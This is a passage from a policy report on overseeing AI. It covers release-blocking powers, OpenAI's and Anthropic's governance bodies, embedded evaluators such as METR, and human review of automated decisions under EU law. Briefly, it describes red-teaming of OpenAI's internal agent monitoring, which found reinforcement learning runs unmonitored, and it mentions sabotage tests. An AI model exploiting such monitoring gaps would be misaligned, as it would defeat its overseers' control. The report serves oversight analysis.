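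The government already had the power to remove models, and Lutnick removed two without a new statute, so leaving Congress out did not protect anyone. A law that requires evidence and lets a judge review it would at least make misuse harder, though it would not stop a president willing to ignore the courts.

Blocking powers can also favour established companies. A large developer can afford lawyers and months of testing, and its existing models stay on sale while a newcomer waits for approval. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by requiring licensed evaluators only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)). Emergency orders favour incumbents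 less than prior approval does, since most newcomers would never receive such an order.

Foreign competitors are harder to deal with. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the federal framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Blocking an American model achieves little if a Chinese open model can do the same damage. But if the American model is clearly more dangerous, even a few months' delay gives others time to repair the systems it could attack.

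Some developers will object that a model's weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the legal question is unsettled but would build free-speech protections into any licensing regime. The Supreme Court set out the classic version of these protections in 1965, when it required film censors to bear the burden of proof, decide quickly and get a prompt ruling from a judge. A prior-approval system with no deadline for decisions would probably fail that test.

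The evidence for stopping a release may be weak. A test may show that a model can give sabotage instructions without showing that anyone will use them, and evaluators can miss a danger. Requiring officials to prove that a catastrophe is imminent might leave them without enough evidence until it has begun, but a very low standard of proof could let them stop almost any release.

Legislators could set the burden of proof according to whether a release can be undone. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did in June, so an emergency order is often enough. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no order can recall the copies. Legislators could therefore require approval only for publishing the weights of models above a high capability threshold. This would put the burden of proof on the developer where a mistake is permanent, and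 most releases would not need approval.

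## Boards, trusts and evaluators inside AI companies

Managers at an AI company decide whether to release a model. Directors, and at some companies a committee or trust, can overrule or replace the managers. Outside evaluators working on site can examine the model and report what they find, but they cannot delay its release.

| Body | Role | Source of its position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive | Decides on releases | The company's Preparedness Framework |
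| OpenAI Foundation's board | Can overrule, by replacing the company's directors | The 2025 restructuring |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can overrule, by halting a release | Conditions agreed with two state attorneys general |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide on releases | The company's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Anthropic's board | Can overrule | The company's charter |
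| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can overrule indirectly, by choosing most directors | The company's charter |
| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire | Only report | Agreements with the companies |

Halting one release is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive. A body that can only dismiss the chief executive may rarely find a dispute that seems to justify doing so.

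### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial business. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman.

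OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but they agreed to bring him back within five days. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and had no seat on its board, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board.

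OpenAI's directors could remove Sam Altman as chief executive, but they could not make employees work for his replacement. They had also told employees and investors almost nothing about their reasons, so people had to decide whether to back a leader they knew without being able to assess the accusation against him. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the previous board had acted within its discretion, but in haste and without a full inquiry. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

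The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is only weak evidence about what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous model. According to WilmerHale, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Employees who rejected the board's vague complaint about candour might accept a delay if directors showed them, for example, that a model had failed 12 of 40 sabotage tests. But they would still own shares whose value depended on new models, and a competitor could still offer them jobs.

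### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left the committee that September, when the company made it independent of management and chose Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, to lead it. The committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' interests with a stated mission. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the restructuring in court, and both obtained conditions before letting it go ahead.

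One condition requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. Another keeps the committee under the Foundation and lets the committee require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the corporation, but can attend its board meetings and see its safety information. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance.

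The committee could have handled the inspector's case in three days without going to court. It could have done so even if the developer had raised its limit from 2 failures to 15, but an attorney general enforcing SB 53 could not have. Because the committee's powers are part of an agreement with the states, OpenAI cannot quietly withdraw them.

The committee's independence is less secure than its powers. When the restructuring took effect, every director of the Foundation except Kolter was also a director of the corporation. The conditions required only one more person to sit only on the Foundation's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange this. Outsiders also cannot easily judge the committee's work. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

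Power over releases would not have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved. The committee's authority over the company's safety practices was more relevant, since it could have covered the test environment and monitoring.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Trust is a small group with no financial stake in the company that holds a special share letting it elect directors. Its members serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes the arrangement shortly before the company went public. The Trust elected four of the seven directors, ordinary shareholders elected two, and investors with preferred shares elected one.

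The Trust cannot halt a release itself. To stop one, its directors would have to persuade or outvote the other directors, or replace the chief executive. But Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the trustees a chance to object through their directors.

A director chosen by the Trust resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. As loops notes, the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. So for several months the trustees had the right to elect a majority of the board, but their appointees did not make up a majority, apparently because the trustees had not filled the seat.

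Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, set out a new voting structure. The company has five classes of common stock, and the public could buy only one of them, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Trust still elects most of the board.

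The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's S-1 filing that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that they can overrule the Trust if employees vote with them (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). In his reading, the Trust will be in charge once enough founders leave. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

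The new structure should protect Anthropic from one of the pressures that defeated OpenAI's board, because outside investors will struggle to force a change of direction. But the founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, so managers whom the Trust's directors are supposed to oversee hold much of the power to overrule the Trust. Some form of override existed from the start, since Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The outcome of a dispute would probably now depend on Anthropic's employees, as it did at OpenAI.

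### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally included an action-forcing rule that the company had imposed on itself. Anthropic promised to pause training a model or hold back its release if the model reached a specified level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready, whatever competitors did.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it requires regular public Risk Reports, some with outside review. Anthropic mainly argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

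That may be good strategy, but it gave managers more discretion. Under the old policy, managers who wanted to continue without the promised safeguards had to break the rule or get it changed, and either would have been embarrassing. Now they can weigh the risks and explain their conclusion in a report. Mowshowitz took the October filing to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic has since voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which is a small exception.

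### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Outside testers used to examine a model mainly when it was finished and about to go on sale. Apollo Research, a British evaluation company, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses only internally, and many depend on its procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

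In September 2026, after the attack, Amodei promised "employee-like" access for embedded evaluators, and Altman then did the same. Anthropic began with METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI named four organisations a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of the agreements have these main terms.

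| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and selected alignment tests |
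| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto the findings | Two public reports, with limits on using what employees say | A public report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in set categories, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
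| Authority over release | None | None | None |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports METR's terms at Anthropic. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the length of Apollo's project, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the project's publication terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

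OpenAI's other two agreements have different purposes. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

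He also thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about its own access, calling it "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

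These limits make it harder to find problems nobody thought to put in the agreement. An engineer who knows that a monitor keeps failing may not be on the approved list. The engineer may also be reluctant to ask, because OpenAI has dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. If the engineer talks, Apollo can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can still disclose that refusal.

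The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger problem, because the Hugging Face attack involved experimental models. If Transluce found a similar danger in an unreleased model, it could not include the result in its public report. But the Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can raise concerns with it directly. Because this is a proper referral to a body that can halt a release, OpenAI's agreement looks better on this point than its narrow access suggests. However, the published terms do not require the committee to respond.

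Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison is accurate for access but misleading for authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can issue orders and penalties, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. Anthropic, by contrast, can revoke any authority METR has over it, as the blogger SE Gyges points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges concludes that METR is not a meaningful check, also citing its small staff and its employees' social ties to people at AI companies.

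### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

One of Anthropic's remaining safety thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause.

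The factor of two is a bigger change than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, notes that progress also depends on computing power, which AI researchers cannot speed up at will. She estimates that a company would have to improve its algorithms two to three times as fast to double overall progress. In a simple model where labour and experimental computing matter equally, the speed of algorithmic improvement grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Because new ideas also get harder to find, she estimates that the required increase in productivity is currently perhaps tenfold. Her estimate is very rough, but it explains why even a small disagreement about whether Anthropic has reached the factor of two matters.

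In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report and finds that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, 1.5 per cent below two, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

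On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed low catastrophic risks, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

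Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for the study's conclusions, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, but readers must largely trust METR that the evidence supports them.

An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had no redactions, although Anthropic had the right to veto it entirely. That review drew only on the company's internal report. METR's team had much deeper access for the acceleration study, so there was much more that Anthropic could redact.

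Anthropic then moved towards METR's view. In the same week as the review, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. In December, the head of Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland wrote to a House of Commons committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions (White, 2026).

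This sequence does not show that METR caused the change. Anthropic had already recorded its doubts in the private August report. It also had an independent reason to be candid in November, because it was about to sell shares and American securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. The reasons it gave on 10 November were its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not its observations of current models. METR may still have had an influence, since Anthropic saw the review before publication to redact it. Dated drafts of the filing might settle the question, but they are not public.

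An earlier case is better evidence that a review can change a report. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR published its original criticism and a second review of the changes it expected in the public version. But METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, so the changes were to the report's argument rather than to the model.

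Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause in February, so crossing the threshold in November did not oblige it to do so. Outsiders also could not easily check whether a pause was necessary. When Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, asked about the redactions, White replied that the company could not provide the unredacted report. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

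### Meta's Oversight Board

AI companies' internal bodies are too new to have much of a public record, but Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has one going back to 2020. Meta funds the board through a trust and cannot take the money back. It must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. Meta does not have to follow the board's policy recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly, normally within 60 days.

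A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the Oversight Board's binding rulings and its recommendations. In January 2023 the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a speech streamed on Facebook, and Meta left the video up. That June the board ruled that Meta had to take the video down, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

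In its annual report for 2022, the Oversight Board said it had received nearly 1.3 million appeals. It published 12 case decisions and overturned Meta in about three-quarters of them. Because the board deliberately picks difficult cases, this rate is weak evidence of how often Meta is wrong. The board issued roughly one decision for every 108,000 appeals, so it can correct very few mistakes directly and has to rely on its policy advice to address the rest.

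The Oversight Board's record on advice is respectable. By April 2023 it had made 191 recommendations, and it counted about two-thirds as fully or partly implemented or in progress. Including those in progress is generous, as the National Transportation Safety Board's figures also suggest. In 2022 the Oversight Board criticised a Meta programme that gave celebrities and politicians extra protection from having their posts removed. Meta promised to carry out 11 of the board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part, rejected five, and was still considering one.

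The board also cannot force Meta to give it information. When it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. The company refused to answer seven and only partly answered two. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and departing from its regular procedure.

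A power to halt one AI model resembles the board's power over one post, but the model matters far more to the company. Meta loses almost nothing by deleting a video, so its compliance with such rulings does not show that OpenAI would readily accept a long delay to its best product. Meta's record on the board's policy recommendations is probably the better guide, since Meta can lose money or political support by changing a policy. That record suggests that a company will take much of such a body's advice but refuse some of the requests that matter most.

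### Speed, knowledge and dependence

An internal body can act faster than any regulator. A committee that sees a failed test on Monday can stop a release planned for Thursday, whereas the European Commission might still be preparing its questions by then. Insiders are also more likely to know which questions to ask. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents, and METR described the results in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). They found that reinforcement learning runs had no monitoring when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The July incidents had also given OpenAI a strong reason to add this monitoring, but an outsider without the access METR and Redwood had would have struggled to find the gap.

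The drawback is that the company controls much of what the evaluators need. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests for more access. Transluce hopes for a second, deeper project in early 2027, which gives it some reason to avoid conflict during the first. But it won't necessarily soften its findings. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic three weeks after the company announced METR's new access, and evaluators who flatter the companies they evaluate would soon lose the reputation that makes them useful.

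Funding can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and workspace. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic that a harsh report could damage.

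Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes. Public funding would give evaluators one less reason to please the company, but the company could still end the arrangement. A legal right to stay would protect their independence more, especially if they could also send unredacted findings to a public authority with the power to stop a release. The British and American testing institutes could receive such findings but have no power to stop a release.

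## Human reviewers of automated decisions

An employee who checks an AI system's output can often reverse the result, which METR's evaluators cannot do. A benefits officer can pay a claim the system marked as fraud, and a recruiter can interview an applicant it ranked last. European legislators treat these reviewers as a safeguard against faulty systems. Whether the safeguard works depends largely on the employer, who decides how many cases each reviewer handles, what evidence they see and what happens to those who disagree with the system.

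### What the EU AI Act will require

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or assesses benefit claims. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any result, and to stop the system with a button or a similar procedure.

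As an extra check on systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border work.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, chooses the reviewers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the regulator.

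None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Steptoe lists both articles among the affected parts of the Act. Until those dates, a deployer whose reviewers have no real authority is not breaching either article.

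### The test in data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. A company can make such a decision if a contract requires it, legislation authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

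Under guidance that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an employer can't escape these rules by having someone click "approve" on every result. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the system's results without influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, repeats this test in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*.

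*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that the AI Act may protect people better than the GDPR, because the GDPR's wording seems to require only that a human took part in the decision, while the AI Act requires effective oversight. That difference is considerably narrowed by GDPR guidance, under which a person who cannot change the result does not count as taking part.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a company that calculates a score and leaves the decision to someone else. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the decisions.

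The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to consumers with low scores. A narrower reading would have left people like OQ without an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the lender generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

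A credit agency cannot avoid Article 22 by citing a loan officer who nearly always follows its score. The court did not say how often the officer would have to depart from the score for Article 22 not to apply. A percentage would be a poor test, since a careful officer might check every file and still agree with an accurate score 98 per cent of the time. To distinguish that officer from one who never opens a file, an auditor would have to re-examine some of the cases in which the officers agreed with the score.

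### What a usable right to override needs

A reviewer with formal authority also needs time, evidence from outside the system, protection from punishment and a way to have the whole system suspended. The AI Act provides for some of these more fully than others.

| What the reviewer needs | What the AI Act provides | How an employer can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to examine a case | No minimum, though "necessary support" might include time | Setting a quota that allows only a glance |
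| Information independent of the system | Tools for interpreting the output, but no right to separate evidence | Showing only the score and the data behind it |
| No penalty for disagreement | A duty to give reviewers authority, but no explicit protection | Marking down staff who override often or work slowly |
| A route to suspend the system | A stop function, and a duty on the deployer to suspend a risky system | Treating each error as a separate case, so that nobody notices a pattern |

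Suppose a database wrongly lists a second job for a benefit claimant, and the system flags the claim as fraud. The officer reviewing the claim will probably confirm the mistake if they can see only the score and the database, but may catch it if they can also call the supposed employer.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overriding a system should not harm a reviewer's career when managers measure staff by the number of cases they complete. It also recommends training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong. An employer could go further and have reviewers record their own view before they see the system's output. This takes longer, but it shows how often the output changes their minds.

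### A quota of 140 cases a day

The following figures are invented. A benefits officer has 420 minutes a day to review 140 recommendations, or three minutes for each. A full review, in which she opens the file and checks the evidence, takes 15 minutes. A glance takes one minute. If she meets the quota, the number of full reviews she can do is

r = (T − n × g) / (f − g)

where T is her working time, n is the number of cases, f is the length of a full review and g is the length of a glance, all in minutes except n. With these figures, r = (420 − 140) / 14 = 20. She glances at the other 120.

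Suppose the system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, a full review catches 80 per cent of the errors and a glance catches 10 per cent. If errors are equally common in the cases the reviewer examines fully and those she only glances at, she will catch about three of the day's 14 errors. Her employer can truthfully report that a human reviewed every decision, although about 11 wrong decisions a day will be approved under her name.

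| Arrangement | Full reviews a day | Errors in her cases | Errors she catches | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 cases | 20 | 14 | 2.8 | 20% |
| 70 cases | 25 | 7 | about 2.5 | 35% |
| 28 cases | 28 | 2.8 | about 2.2 | 80% |
| 140 cases, with half the errors among the 20 she reviews fully | 20 | 14 | 6.3 | 45% |

Halving the quota would give the officer time for only five more full reviews, because she would still have to glance at the rest. To review all 140 cases properly, the agency would need five officers instead of one. Choosing the right 20 cases would help more than halving the quota and would not require more staff. But if the agency chooses them by the system's confidence score, she will rarely see its high-confidence errors.

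If an officer must also spend ten minutes writing a justification for each override, examining and reversing a case takes her 25 minutes, in which she could have glanced at and approved 25 others. If her bonus or contract renewal is at stake, this gives her a reason to approve cases without examining them closely.

### How well people correct AI systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted purely automated decisions, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green concluded from the available evidence that people mostly could not do what these policies expected of them. He argued that the policies therefore gave governments cover for using faulty algorithms. In his view, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use,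 show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval.

One of the strongest counterexamples comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff had seen with corrected ones. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when ignoring it required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and the county's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit the family. Because these were real decisions, the study is better evidence about working conditions than most laboratory experiments.

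Separate evidence does not guarantee good review, however. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They had each image in front of them, along with a suggestion from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. A real product might have a much lower error rate, so the experiment shows how far people can be misled rather than how often it happens in hospitals.

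European Commission researchers tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan, either alone or with advice from one of two AI systems. One system ignored gender and nationality, while the other favoured men and Germans.

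The researchers warned participants that relying on the biased system might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the fair one. Professionals working alone had slightly favoured women, while those using the biased system favoured men. This is a problem for Article 14, which requires that reviewers can remain aware of automation bias, because these participants knew about the system's bias and were still influenced by it.

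Participants did not always follow the system's recommendation. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following either system. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take an algorithm's advice. Participants sometimes overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences. In later interviews, they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) calls for clearer guidelines on when to override the system.

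More recent experiments help explain what makes people correct a system. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. They presented the figures as AI suggestions but had written them themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong.

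People who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. Their overall accuracy barely changed, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. An agency that worries mainly about missed errors therefore has a reason to make overriding quick, but requiring a little effort from reviewers may do no harm if the agency worries equally about unnecessary changes.

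A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. But people who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than those who liked it. Participants caught 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Telling reviewers to be vigilant will not help much if they do not know the rules, which supports the AI Act's emphasis on competence.

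These participants were online workers with no stake in the figures. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all used experts on tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine had similar conditions, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, and recorded automation bias in 3.9 per cent of cases among the cadets and 9.0 per cent among the public. But the cadets' training did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice.

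Experts are still prone to automation bias in some settings. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed knee injuries from scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI help. Because this is a share of their errors rather than of their diagnoses, it does not show that they did worse with the AI than without it. In hiring, *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people advised by a racially biased AI chose its favoured candidates up to 90 per cent of the time, while people without AI chose equally between groups. That is far above the 55 per cent in the Commission's experiment, so the strength of the effect depends on the task and on how the system presents its advice.

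Human review can catch faulty results, but an employer cannot assume that it does. The simplest way to check is to slip cases with known errors into the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer corrects. With this test, the benefits officer's employer would soon learn that she was catching one in five errors.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic rather than AI, but it shows what can happen when reviewers can correct individual results but not the system that produced them. From 2016 the government used an automated system to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If they did not explain a discrepancy, the system often divided the annual figure evenly across the year.

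Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting no income. Her annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat her as having earned $1,000 in each fortnight she reported no income, and claim back some of her benefits.

Officials used to check discrepancies like this before raising a debt, and could ask employers for payroll records. They handled roughly 20,000 cases a year. The automated scheme sent up to 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to show that they had not been overpaid, using payslips that could be several years old. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer with no power to stop the letters, warned senior managers in early 2017 that the system was producing false debts.

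People could also appeal to a tribunal. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that an average of annual income was not enough to prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in several later cases. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions, but it accepted each loss and kept using the method on everyone else. Carney's rulings bound the department only in the cases before him, and other recipients could not easily cite them because the tribunal did not publish decisions at his level. Later that year the government did not renew his appointment, though nobody has shown that his rulings were the reason.

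The scheme continued for more than two and a half years after his first ruling. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, and soon afterwards it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt, against a former student named Deanna Amato, had no legal basis. A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had received legal advice against income averaging before the scheme began.

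The tribunal met most of the conditions for good review. Its members had time, could examine payslips and had clear authority to set a debt aside, but they had no way to suspend the scheme. Under the EU's AI Act, reviewers who kept finding the same error could trigger the deployer's duty to suspend the system, but only if someone collected their findings and the deployer accepted that the findings revealed a risk. An agency determined to treat every reversal as a one-off could probably delay a suspension for a long time.

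### Blame without control

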